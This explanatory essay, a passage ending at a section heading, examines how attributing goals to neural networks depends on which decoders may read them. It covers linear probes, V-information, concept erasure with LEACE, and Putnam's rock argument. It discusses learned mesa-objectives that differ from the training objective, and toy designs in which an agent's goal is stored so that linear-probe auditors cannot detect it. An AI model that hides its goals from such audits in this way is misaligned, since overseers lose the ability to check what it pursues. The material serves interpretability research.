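# Whether a system has a goal depends on which decoders may read it

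## What does it mean to read a goal off a system?

A goal is an outcome that organises a system's behaviour, in that the system tends to do whatever makes that outcome more likely. People read goals off one another, and off animals, mostly by watching what they do. Safety researchers now want to do the same with artificial neural networks, whose goals nobody can simply look up. They can record every number a network computes as well as observe its behaviour, but they have no agreed way of getting from those numbers to a statement such as "its goal is the north exit". *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that steers through small grid mazes, and acknowledges at the outset that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

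A decoder is a function that takes a system's internal state or behaviour and returns a prediction about some variable, such as the system's goal. With an elaborate enough decoder, one can find almost any goal in almost any system, but if one allows only very simple decoders, one can miss a goal that the system really has. So two careful people can examine the same machine and disagree about whether it has a certain goal only because they allowed different decoders.

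### Activations and probes

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the adjustable numbers in those steps, called weights, which normally stay fixed once the network is in use. The numbers the network computes while turning an input into an output are called activations, and they change with every input. A language model produces thousands of activations at each layer for every word or word fragment it processes.

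To find out what the activations at some layer reveal, researchers usually train a probe. They run the network on many inputs for which they already know the answer (whether the subject of a sentence is plural, say), store the activations next to the answers, and fit a second, much smaller model that predicts the one from the other. Then they test it on fresh inputs. The simplest common kind is the linear probe, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write as

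ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers the probe learns, and g is a fixed function that turns the total into a prediction. The probe can only weight the activations and add them up. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the tool and found that the classes a network had learned to tell apart became steadily easier to separate this way at deeper layers.

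*Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova et al., 2021) defines a probe more generally, as a trained model that finds the best mapping from activations to some target features "subject to constraints on the functional form". The experimenter picks these constraints, and the set of decoders that satisfy them is the decoder family.

A probe is not part of the network it examines. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) stresses that researchers train it afterwards, on a frozen network that would behave identically without it. A successful probe therefore shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Activations can contain information from earlier processing that no later step uses. To test for use, researchers change an internal state and observe whether the output changes. A failed probe is even harder to interpret. According to Barez and colleagues,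 low accuracy could mean that the information is absent or that the probe was too weak to extract it. The accuracy figure alone does not show which is true.

### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory has a standard way of measuring how much one thing reveals about another. It starts from entropy, the uncertainty in a variable Y before anyone looks:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the possible values of Y, and p(y) is the probability of each. For a fair coin, both probabilities are ½ and log₂ ½ is −1, so the entropy is one bit. A coin with two heads has zero entropy.

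Mutual information is the amount by which seeing another variable, X, reduces that uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Suppose X is a witness's report of the toss. If the witness is always right, no uncertainty remains and the report carries one bit. If the witness was watching a different coin, the report carries no information about the toss. If the witness is wrong at random about one toss in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the report carries about 0.53 bits.

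Neither formula includes the effort needed to decode a report. If the reliable witness writes each result in a code that can in principle be broken, the report still carries exactly one bit, even if breaking the code would take a thousand years. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) opens with this problem. Encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, but an eavesdropper who cannot break the cipher learns nothing from them. The paper proposes measuring usable information instead, which is how much the best decoder in an allowed family improves its prediction when it sees the state.

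### Goals, beliefs and objectives

Habits organise behaviour too, so the opening sentence's description of a goal needs a little more. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) identifies two properties of goals. They control behaviour in a rational way, and they combine with other goals and with new knowledge. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that regular stretching prevents it. Experimenters test animals for the second property by briefly training a rat to find water in a maze, then moving the water. If the rat stops running to the old spot, that is evidence of a goal, whereas if it keeps running there, it seems to be acting more out of habit. Abel and Ho do not offer the two properties as necessary and sufficient conditions, and nobody seems to have a definition that provides such conditions. For most purposes here, the simplest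 sort of goal is enough, namely a set of states of the world into which an agent steers its environment, as in *General agents contain world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025).

A belief is an internal state that represents something as true or probable and guides what the system does. A goal can have the same content as a belief. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes between an AI system believing that an earthquake has happened and having an earthquake as a goal. Finding "earthquake" in the activations with a decoder does not establish which of the two is present. Chalmers also suggests a way to use such terms without presupposing a mind. A thermostat may have no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense, but it plausibly has a representation of the present temperature and a goal temperature. Most of the argument requires only this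 minimal sense of "goal".

A world model is a set of internal states that correspond to states of the environment under an allowed decoder, so any claim about world models also depends on which decoders are allowed. World models matter to safety as much as goals do. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) imagines a drone that has the harmless goal of delivering a pizza but whose map labels a highway as the delivery address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic.

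*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the distinction between a trained system's base objective and its mesa-objective. The base objective is the quantity that training optimises, such as an agent's score in a game. The mesa-objective is the objective that the trained system itself optimises, if it optimises anything. The paper counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap doesn't qualify, even though its designer optimised it to keep water in a bottle. In the paper's example of a mismatch, an agent trains in mazes where every door is red. The base objective rewards reaching a door, but the agent might learn the mesa-objective of reaching red things. Its score would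 not reveal this until someone put it in a maze with blue doors and red furniture. Someone who could look inside the agent might find out sooner, provided that "explicitly represented" means represented in a way that the available decoders can read.

### Two agents and two exits

In a toy example, an agent stands in a building with a north exit and a south exit. At the start of each episode, a fair coin flip picks one exit, and the agent walks there, going around any obstacles. Its memory holds two bits, which it sets at the start and reads as it walks.

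Engineers build the agent in two designs. In design A, the first bit is 1 for north and 0 for south, and the second bit is noise from another fair coin. In design B, the first bit is the noise, and the second is set so that the two bits differ when the exit is north and match when it is south. The exit in B is therefore the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

| Exit | Noise | Memory in A | Memory in B |
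|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| North | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| South | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| South | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Anyone who knows the design of either memory and sees both of its bits can always name the exit, so each memory has one bit of mutual information with the exit. Both designs store the same two coin tosses, and a simple rule converts either memory into the other. B is in effect an encrypted message stored with its key.

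A linear decoder can only weight the bits and add them, and its output function, if it is of the usual kind, turns a larger total into a higher probability of "north". An observer restricted to linear decoders can still read design A by putting all the weight on the first bit, but no weights work for design B. A linear decoder has to treat a change in the first bit the same way whatever the second bit is, so turning the first bit from 0 to 1 always raises the probability of "north", always lowers it, or never changes it. In B, that change switches the correct answer from south to north when the second bit is 0, and from north to south when it is 1. With well-chosen weights and a cut-off on the total, a linear decoder can get at most three of the four memories right.

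There is a decent case both for and against saying that the goal is in B. The agent reaches the correct exit every time, which it could not do unless its memory determined the exit, and a single comparison of two bits recovers that exit. But a safety auditor whose protocol permits only linear probes would not find a reliable record of any destination in B. The auditor could switch to a richer family of decoders, though there has to be some limit, because a rich enough decoder may be computing the destination itself, and its success would then be little evidence about the agent.

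Researchers who build probes have not settled which decoders should count. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a split in the field. Some advocate minimal probes, so that any success can be attributed to the network. Others advocate the most expressive probe available, because they worry that a weak one underestimates what information is there. In design B, a strict member of the first camp would miss the goal, while a member of the second would find all of it. The observer might choose the decoders according to what they need to know. Alternatively, the standard might come from the system itself, since its later stages have to extract the exit from the memory and are therefore a decoder.

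### Activations, weights and behaviour

The memory bits in the example correspond to activations. A decoder can also take a system's weights or behaviour as input, and what it might find differs in each case.

A system's current goal is best read from its activations, which in the example change from one episode to the next, as the coin does. Intervening on activations also reveals a difference between the designs that probes obscure. In A, flipping the first bit makes the agent turn round, but flipping the noise bit doesn't affect its behavior. In B, flipping either bit sends the agent to the wrong exit, even though each bit alone is a fair coin, independent of the destination. Interventions also help with the earthquake problem. The first bit in A is equally a record of how the coin fell, but it is reasonable to treat it as a goal because the agent's steps follow it.

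Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing ones that it can call up when needed, which it would encode in its weights. The agent's weights contain no trace of today's exit, but they contain the policy of going to whichever exit the memory specifies. Such things are hard to read from weights. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and trained probes to identify from the raw weights which task each network had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance. This result counts against the particular decoders they tried, but they also infer that goals are not directly encoded, because very different weights can serve the same goal. That inference seems too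 strong. The weights determine every answer a network gives, so a decoder that ran each network on examples from both tasks could identify the network's task from examples where the tasks call for different answers.

Behaviour is the oldest source of evidence about goals, and some philosophers have held that it is the only legitimate one. In the 1970s Donald Davidson set out to recover a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone, while David Lewis allowed the interpreter all the physical facts about the person, including internal ones. Chalmers treats work on the internals of networks as a descendant of Lewis's version. Someone who watches only which exit the agent takes cannot tell design A from design B and never has to consider exclusive-or. One drawback is that behaviour reveals the exit only once the agent has begun to move, whereas the memory settles it at the start. Behaviour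 is also ambiguous in a way that more observation may not resolve, because, as Levine notes, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a world model. An agent that walks north may be aiming for the north exit, or for the south exit with a map that has north and south reversed.

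## How is information measured when only some decoders are allowed?

Mutual information assumes an observer who makes the best possible use of what they see. Xu and colleagues drop that assumption by restricting the observer to a chosen family of decoders, V, and keep the rest of the definition.

### The definition

A decoder in this theory does not name an exit outright. It gives each exit a probability, and its penalty is the log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the exit that turned out to be right. A decoder that gave the right exit a probability of ½ loses 1 bit. At 0.9 the loss is 0.15 bits, at 0.01 it is 6.6 bits, and a decoder that ruled out the right exit altogether suffers an infinite loss. Every decoder also has a prediction for the case where it sees nothing. The definitions are

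H_V(Y) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that decoder f assigns to the true value of Y when given X, and f[∅](Y) is the probability it assigns without X. E is the average over cases, and "inf" is the lowest average that decoders in V can reach or come arbitrarily close to. The first two quantities are V-entropies, and the third is the V-information.

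Xu and colleagues require a family of decoders V to have "optional ignorance": for any prediction a decoder in V makes, V must also contain a decoder that always makes that prediction, whatever its input and even with no input. Without this condition, information could be negative. Suppose V contained only one decoder, which assigns 50% to each of two exits when it has no input and 99% to the wrong exit when given the agent's memory. Its loss would be 1 bit without the memory and 6.6 bits with it, so the memory would carry about −5.6 bits of information, because V has no decoder that ignores it. Optional ignorance adds a decoder that always assigns 50% to each exit, which raises the figure to zero. Linear decoders meet the condition because their weights can all be set to zero, leaving only the constant term.

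### Special cases and properties

If V contains every possible decoder, the best one outputs the true probability of each value of Y given X, and V-information equals mutual information. V can also be a family for predicting a number, in which each decoder outputs a bell curve of fixed width, centred on a weighted sum of the activations. Log loss then amounts to squared error plus a constant, and V-information is the variance of Y times R², the fraction of that variance that a linear regression explains. The R² of a linear probe is therefore V-information for this family, up to scale.

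V-information is never negative, and it is zero when X and Y are independent. Unlike mutual information, it can change when X and Y are swapped, because predicting Y from X can be much easier than predicting X from Y. For example, multiplying two large primes is quick, but recovering them from the product is believed to be very slow. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, produced a similar gap with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that a simple rule updates step by step. A neural network learned to predict the row eight steps ahead as well as Shannon's theory permits. When it had to predict the starting row from the final one, it did not reach that limit.

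The biggest departure from Shannon is that processing can increase usable information. The data processing inequality states that no computation on X can increase its mutual information with Y. Xu and colleagues argue that this is the wrong rule for bounded observers. Decrypting a message creates usable information because ordinary language-processing functions can learn far more about, say, its topic from the plain text than from the encrypted text. They see the same effect in neural networks, whose layers turn raw pixels into features that a simple classifier can use.

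Another test used video clips of digits that move by fixed rules. Every pair of frames in a clip has the same mutual information, so mutual information cannot show which frames are neighbours. V-information, with an image-predicting network as the family of allowed decoders, generally fell as frames grew further apart, and it recovered their order over gaps of fewer than nine frames.

Adding decoders to a family can reduce V-information. V-entropy is the best loss the family can achieve, and V-information is the V-entropy without an observation minus the V-entropy with it. Adding decoders never raises either V-entropy, but it can lower the first by more than the second. Suppose the agent's exit is north 90% of the time, and take a family of four decoders. Three ignore the agent's memory and always predict "certainly north", "certainly south" or "fifty-fifty". The fourth reads the exit from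 the memory with certainty, and predicts fifty-fifty if it has no memory to read. Without the memory, the best loss is 1 bit, because a wrong prediction made with certainty has infinite loss. With the memory, the best loss is zero, so the V-information is 1 bit. If every decoder is allowed, one can predict "90% north" without the memory, which lowers that loss to 0.47 bits and the V-information to the same value.

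So V-information can fall as the family grows, and it can exceed mutual information. To show when this happens, we can use what *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) calls the "V-entropy gap", the amount by which a family's V-entropy exceeds the Shannon entropy. V-information equals mutual information plus the gap without X, minus the gap with X. If a family contains a constant decoder that states the true base rates, the gap without X is zero. Among such families, V-information does not fall as the family grows, and it cannot exceed mutual information. Linear decoders with a free constant term and the usual output function meet this condition. The bell-curve family does not, because its width is fixed. Recording the target in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its V-information by ten thousand but leaves the mutual information unchanged.

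### The two exits in bits

In the two-exit example, design A stores the exit in the first bit of memory and noise in the second. Design B stores noise in the first bit and sets the second so that the bits differ exactly when the exit is north. A fair coin picks the exit, so a blind observer loses 1 bit in either case. A linear decoder forms a total from the two bits, m₁ and m₂,

t = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + b

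and an S-shaped function turns the total into a probability of "north", with zero becoming ½.

In design A, a linear decoder can use w₁ = 2k, w₂ = 0 and b = −k. The total is then k when the exit is north and −k when it is south. With k = 5 the loss is 0.01 bits, and raising k brings it arbitrarily close to zero, so linear decoders get 1 bit.

In design B, the north memories are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the south memories are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both pairs average to (½, ½), so north and south have the same average total whatever the weights. The graph of log loss against the total bends upwards, so the average loss over two memories is at least the loss at their average total. No linear decoder can therefore do better than one that ignores the memory and always outputs this average total. The best loss is 1 bit, and the V-information is zero.

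This is compatible with a linear decoder with a cut-off getting three of the four memories in B right, because that decoder is most confident where it is wrong. If its totals for the three correct memories are each 1 away from the cut-off, its total for the remaining memory must be 3 away, toward the wrong exit. Its average loss is then 1.44 bits, which is worse than a coin flip. An auditor who counts correct answers and one who measures log loss would therefore report different results for design B, even with the same decoders.

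If the decoder can also use the product m₁m₂, it can compute k(2m₁ + 2m₂ − 4m₁m₂ − 1), which equals k for both north memories and −k for both south ones. The loss again goes to zero as k grows, so B yields 1 bit. Design B also proves that the data processing inequality fails for V-information. Replacing the first bit of B with the exclusive-or of the two bits turns B into a memory of type A, which raises the V-information for linear decoders from 0 to 1 bit. Finzi and colleagues point out that Xu and colleagues never formally proved this failure.

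A third design, C, falls in between. Its first bit is the exit, flipped with probability 0.1, and its second bit is 1 when a flip has occurred. A decoder that uses only the first bit is right nine times in ten and loses 0.47 bits, so it gains 0.53. A linear decoder cannot gain more by also using the second bit. It can only add a fixed amount to the total when that bit is 1, which pushes the prediction towards north or south. The two exits are still equally likely after a flip, so a push either way lowers the gain on average, and the best weight for the second bit is zero. A decoder with a product term can reverse its reading of the first bit whenever the second bit is 1, so it gains the full bit.

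| Design | Linear decoders | Linear plus product term | All decoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| B | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| C | 0.53 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

### Family, target and distribution

The differences along each row of the table come from the choice of decoder family, but the choice of target matters as much. In Design B, linear decoders get no information about the exit but a full bit about the noise, which the first bit stores directly. A memory is therefore "linearly readable" only with respect to a particular target.

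The measured information also depends on the distribution of inputs. Suppose the noise in design B comes from a biased coin that lands on 1 only a tenth of the time. The second bit is now the exit, flipped with probability 0.1, and the first bit records the flip. This is design C with its bits in the other order, and linear decoders now get 0.53 bits instead of 0. If the noise is never 1, they get the full bit. The agent's wiring and the exits it walks to are the same in each case. An auditor who tested the agent only in episodes where the exit was north would get 0 bits from every decoder family, because the exit would already be known.

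V-information does not depend on how the system uses its own state. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems that each have one bit of V-information relative to the same family of decoders, although one makes no classification errors and the other is wrong half the time.

### Estimating V-information from samples

Nobody knows the true averages in a real network, so researchers estimate them from N recorded examples. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

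|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4R_N + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

where Î_V is the V-information computed on the sample. B is a limit on how extreme the decoders' log probabilities can be. R_N is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how well its losses can be made to track N random plus and minus signs. A rich family can track almost any pattern of signs in a small sample, so its R_N is large. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

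The bound is conservative. If the decoders never give any outcome a probability below 1/32, B is 5 bits. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is then 0.27 bits with 10,000 examples and 2.7 bits with 100, which is too large to be useful for a target that has only 1 bit of entropy.

A rich family of decoders can also overfit. Suppose 100 recorded memories are all different, and each is later labeled "north" or "south" by a coin toss. A decoder that can store a lookup table will predict every label, so the information estimated from the sample will be about 1 bit when the true value is zero. Linear decoders are safer. For the bell-curve family with weights of limited size, the paper's bound depends on the size of the activations, not directly on their number.

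In practice, researchers train a decoder on one set of examples and measure its loss on another, so that memorising doesn't inflate the estimate. But the estimate will be too low if training doesn't find the best decoder in the family. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) uses V-information to check datasets for shortcuts, and treats anything below 0.01 bits as zero for roughly this reason. In one dataset, the task is to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With a mid-sized language model as the family, the full sentence pairs carried 0.969 bits about the answer, and the words the two sentences shared carried 0.289 bits by themselves.

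### Subtracting a baseline

A probe can succeed for a dull reason. Most English words have a usual part of speech, so a probe that finds parts of speech in a deep layer may only be recognising words. The customary remedy was to train one probe on the layer and another on a baseline, such as a fixed vector for each word, and to subtract the second score from the first. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, noticed a flaw in this. A layer that stored only the exceptions, the cases where a word is not doing its usual job, would score worse than the baseline even though it holds exactly what the baseline lacks. They propose conditional V-information instead:

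I_V(R→Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, R)

R is the layer's representation and B is now the baseline. Both probes receive B as input, and the measure counts only the information that R adds to it.

Design C shows the difference when the first bit is the baseline, the flip record is added to it, and decoders may use product terms. The record alone gives no information about the exit, so the old method gives 0 − 0.53 = −0.53 bits. The conditional method gives 0.47 bits, which is the uncertainty the record actually removes. For linear decoders, the conditional figure is zero.

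Hewitt and colleagues applied this to ELMo and RoBERTa, two language models from 2018 and 2019, using linear probes. The old method found that ELMo's first contextual layer carried 0.20 bits about the part of speech beyond the baseline, and the second carried 0.16. The conditional method gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline came from the network losing information about the word itself. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information that is not available from the word alone lasted into much deeper layers than earlier probing had suggested. Conditioning changed the results for sentiment little. The method also works for numerical targets. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) measures what text adds to a numerical forecast as the R² with the text minus the R² without it.

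For a goal, the obvious baseline is the agent's input. If its instructions mention the north exit, a probe that finds "north" in the activations might just be recovering the instructions. Mutual information cannot rule this out, because a network without randomness computes its activations from its input, so the activations never add Shannon information to the input. Conditional V-information can be above zero when the network has computed something that the allowed decoders could not compute from the input.

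### Erasing a concept for some readers

Researchers sometimes want the V-information about a concept to be zero, either to stop a classifier from using a concept such as gender or to see whether a network's behaviour changes when the concept is removed. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) say that an edit guards a concept against family V if the V-information about the concept in the edited activations is below some small threshold. They call this log-linear guardedness when V is the family of linear decoders with the usual output function.

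*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that linear decoders can recover nothing about a concept if and only if the activations have the same average for every value of the concept. Design B happens to satisfy this condition. The paper also gives a formula for the edit that meets the condition with the least average squared change to the activations. The edit rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes whatever correlates with the concept, then undoes the rescaling.

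In design A, LEACE would set the first bit to ½ in every episode, so no decoder could recover the exit. In design B, it would change nothing, because the averages are already equal. The agent would still walk to the correct exit, even though no linear decoder could recover that exit from its memory.

Even a reader built from linear parts can get around the guarantee. Ravfogel and colleagues describe data in four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane. As in design B, the concept has one value in two diagonally opposite quadrants and the other value in the remaining two. A linear classifier with two classes cannot leak the concept, at least for a simplified family that they analyse, but one with four classes can identify the quadrant, which fully determines the concept. It can do this because choosing the highest of four totals is not a linear step.

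Nonlinear probes can recover much of the information that LEACE hides from linear ones in real networks. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to the activations of four image networks on photographs of faces, covering 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. Each probe's score was the probability that it ranked a face with the attribute above a face without it, so guessing would score 0.5. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as the theorem guarantees. On new faces, linear probes scored between 0.538 and 0.554, because the guarantee covers only the distribution the eraser was fitted to. Small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

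He and colleagues also studied chest X-rays, in a setting where a hospital wants to share activations that reveal a collapsed lung but conceal whether the patient had a chest tube. After LEACE, an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still rank patients with the same diagnosis by whether they had a tube, with a score of 0.771. They prove that this problem is partly unavoidable, because when the diagnosis and the tube are correlated, no edit can hide the tube from linear readers both overall and within each diagnosis without also destroying the linear signal for the diagnosis.

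A network's own later layers are also decoders. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to remove a measure of an object's spatial extent from the averaged activations of a network. After one more attention sub-layer, which mixes activations from different positions in the input, a linear probe recovered the measure with an R² of 0.909, compared with 0.912 without erasure. LEACE had constrained only the average over positions, so the individual positions still held information from which the network could rebuild the measure. This casts doubt on experiments that erase a concept at one layer, see no change in behaviour, and conclude that the network never used it.

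Nonlinear erasers do better, but their success also depends on the family of decoders considered. Xu and colleagues had already found that features trained to hide a sensitive attribute from one kind of neural network tended to leak it to others. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) therefore tests its edited activations with three extra kinds of probe. On a set of biographies, these probes predicted gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. On a second dataset, one probe beat the same kind of baseline by about seven points. These leaks are small, but an untested decoder might find larger ones. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) presents its results as improvements at a given level of linear leakage, not as complete removal.

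### Charging for the decoder

V-information treats each decoder as either allowed or forbidden. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure in which longer decoders simply cost more. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they look for the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data. The length of the winning program is the "epiplexity" of the data, meaning the structure that an observer with that much time can extract. The remaining term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random.

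The main theoretical example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from a truly random one. The string's Shannon entropy is only the length of the seed, but its time-bounded entropy is nearly the length of the whole string, and its epiplexity is close to constant. Experiments with cellular automata gave similar results. Networks learned the data from one rule almost at once and could not learn the data from another at all. They kept learning from the data of a third rule, which produces patterns that move and collide, and this data had the highest epiplexity.

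Finzi and colleagues object that V-entropy limits the time needed to run a decoder but not the time needed to find one, so the best decoder in V may be one that no feasible training would produce. They also object that it measures only the unpredictable part of the data and does not measure how much structure a decoder had to contain to predict the rest.

The paper also defines a conditional version, which covers predicting an exit from a memory. Designs A and B would score nearly the same under it, because the program for B is longer by only one exclusive-or, which is trivial over thousands of episodes. This seems closer to common sense than giving one design 1 bit and the other 0. But the measure is hard to compute. The paper's quick estimate, the area under a network's training curve above its final loss, is not rigorous, as the paper acknowledges, and its rigorous method usually takes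 two to ten times as long. The result also still depends on the choice of time limit, T. A memory that held the exit in a breakable cipher would count as random below some value of T and as readable above it.

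## What happens if any decoder is allowed?

Philosophers faced this problem long before anyone trained a probe, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program. A program is abstract, so someone has to specify a decoder, which matches the object's physical states to the program's states. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that if any decoder is allowed, every ordinary object runs every program.

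### Putnam's rock

Putnam's argument concerns finite automata, machines with a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state. He was arguing against functionalism, the view that having a mind means running the right program. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the construction step by step.

Putnam argued that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because it is always exposed to radiation from its changing surroundings. If so, the states it passes through in each minute from 12:00 to 12:07 form seven sets, s₁ to s₇, with no members in common. An automaton that alternates between states A and B, starting with A, goes through ABABABA in seven steps. The rock goes through the same sequence, one step per minute, if a decoder reads any state in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇ as A and any state in s₂, s₄ or s₆ as B.

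The recipe works for any automaton that takes no input. Someone can run the automaton on paper, list its state at each minute, and use that list as the decoder. If the two states are "heading for the north exit" and "heading for the south exit", the rock has a goal that changes every minute.

John Searle made a similar but less detailed argument in 1990. He claimed that, under the right interpretation, his wall is running WordStar, a word processor of the time. He concluded that computation depends on the observer and is not part of the physics.

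### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that Putnam's decoder records only what happened on one occasion. To implement an automaton, a system must also satisfy counterfactuals, such as that if it were in any state that counts as A, it would move to one that counts as B. The rock fails this requirement because a slight change in its surroundings at 12:03 could have put it in a state that is not on the list. Putnam's construction also assigns no physical states to the automaton states that a particular run never visits, and most automata have such states.

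Chalmers himself shows that this requirement is easy to meet. Suppose the object contains a clock, which steps through a fixed sequence whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The decoder can use dial position 1 for the run that actually happened, position 2 for a run that starts from a state the first run missed, and so on until the runs cover every state. All the counterfactuals then hold, so any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no inputs. Chalmers takes this to show that such automata have too little structure to describe a mind.

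Unlike a clock, an automaton with inputs has to react to them. Putnam claimed separately that any system with the right outputs for its inputs implements every automaton that behaves that way. This claim also fails for inputs that never arrived, but adding a dial and a memory that records every input so far is enough to repair it. The decoder can then work out the automaton's state from the record. Chalmers imagines one machine that outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another that checks whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. With an input record and a dial, the first machine implements the second.

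Chalmers's solution is to require that the automaton's state consist of several components, each in its own region of the physical system, and that every combination of their values lead to the right next combination. In principle, a system can still meet this requirement trivially if each component keeps a copy of everything that has happened in all of them. But with three components, the copies triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long, which is more than any physical system could hold. Chalmers adds that the components must be independent in some such sense, though a weaker condition than separate regions might be enough. Otherwise, each component could depend on the whole system through an arbitrary mapping, and an automaton with parts would be no harder to implement than one without.

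Not everyone accepts that counterfactuals matter. *Counterfactuals Cannot Count* (Bishop 2002) argues only that every open system goes through the states of one program on one input over a finite time, and holds that this is enough to refute functionalism about conscious experience. Shagrir objects instead that the available theories of implementation let one system implement several complex automata at once. Chalmers accepts this, since a computer can run two programs. A similar result would be tolerable for goals. An agent with two readable goals is odd, but attributing a goal to an agent is uninformative if every goal can be read from it.

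A more recent proposal, Choi's *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), avoids automata. Choi counts the independent outputs a system can give to different inputs, then divides the logarithm of that number by the length of the system's description. A rock scores about zero because its responses are easy to predict from one another. However, both the count and the description's length depend on a chosen level of description, as Choi acknowledges, so an observer still has to decide what counts as an output.

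### The waterfall test

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested a test based on computational resources in his 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. Suppose someone claims that a waterfall plays chess, given a suitable way of encoding positions and moves in the water. Aaronson compares a chess program that may consult the waterfall with programs that may not. If a program without access to the waterfall plays just as well, using about as much time and memory, then the waterfall contributed nothing and the encoding did the computation. He conjectured that such a program always exists for waterfalls.

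Putnam's rock fails this test, because whoever builds the decoder has to run the automaton first, and the rock serves only as a clock. A forum post, *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, replaces the rock with a list of consecutive integers, in which integer N stands for step N of any computation you like. The post also denies that every mapping contains the computation in this way. This seems right, since reading the digits on a pocket calculator is far less work than multiplying two ten-digit numbers. *Caio Petroncini's Shortform* points out that the mapping from a chip's voltages to bits is settled before any program runs, whereas Putnam's mapping can only be constructed afterwards by someone who knows what the computation did.

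In the two-exit example, the decoder for design B must compare two bits, but it still passes the test. Without the agent's memory, the decoder could identify the result of the coin flip no better than chance. The result of the test is less clear if the decoder can also read instructions that name the exit. Conditional V-information is useful in that case.

The waterfall test works best for tasks that take a lot of computation, such as chess. Naming one of two exits takes almost none, so comparing how much computation is needed may not show whether the system or the decoder named the exit.

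### Decoding any function of the input

Neural networks react to their inputs, so the simplest objection to the rock does not apply to them. But many of them have something very like Chalmers's input record. Suppose that a layer produces different activations for every different input. Mathematicians call such a layer injective. If h(x) is the layer's activations for input x, then for any function f whatsoever,

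f(x) = f(h⁻¹(h(x)))

A decoder can work out what the input was and then apply f to it. So when V contains every decoder, the layer's V-information about f(x) equals the entropy of f(x), whatever f is.

Injectivity is easy to satisfy. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that even an untrained transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is injective at every layer with probability 1 if its weights are random and its activations are exact real numbers. They also ran a small trained network of another type on 1.28 million random inputs, repeated this ten times, and never found two inputs with the same activations.

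Suppose a language model steers an agent, and each of 20 prompts names one of two exits. One decoder reads the named exit from the model's activations, and another reads the other exit just as accurately. There are 2²⁰ (just over a million) ways to assign an exit to each prompt. If any decoder is allowed, there is one that reads each of these assignments from the activations, but at most one assignment matches the agent's behaviour.

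More data, the usual remedy for overfitting, doesn't always fix this problem. The decoder that returns the unnamed exit will also be right about new prompts, because it has learned a rule that works but isn't the agent's.

### Interventions and alignment maps

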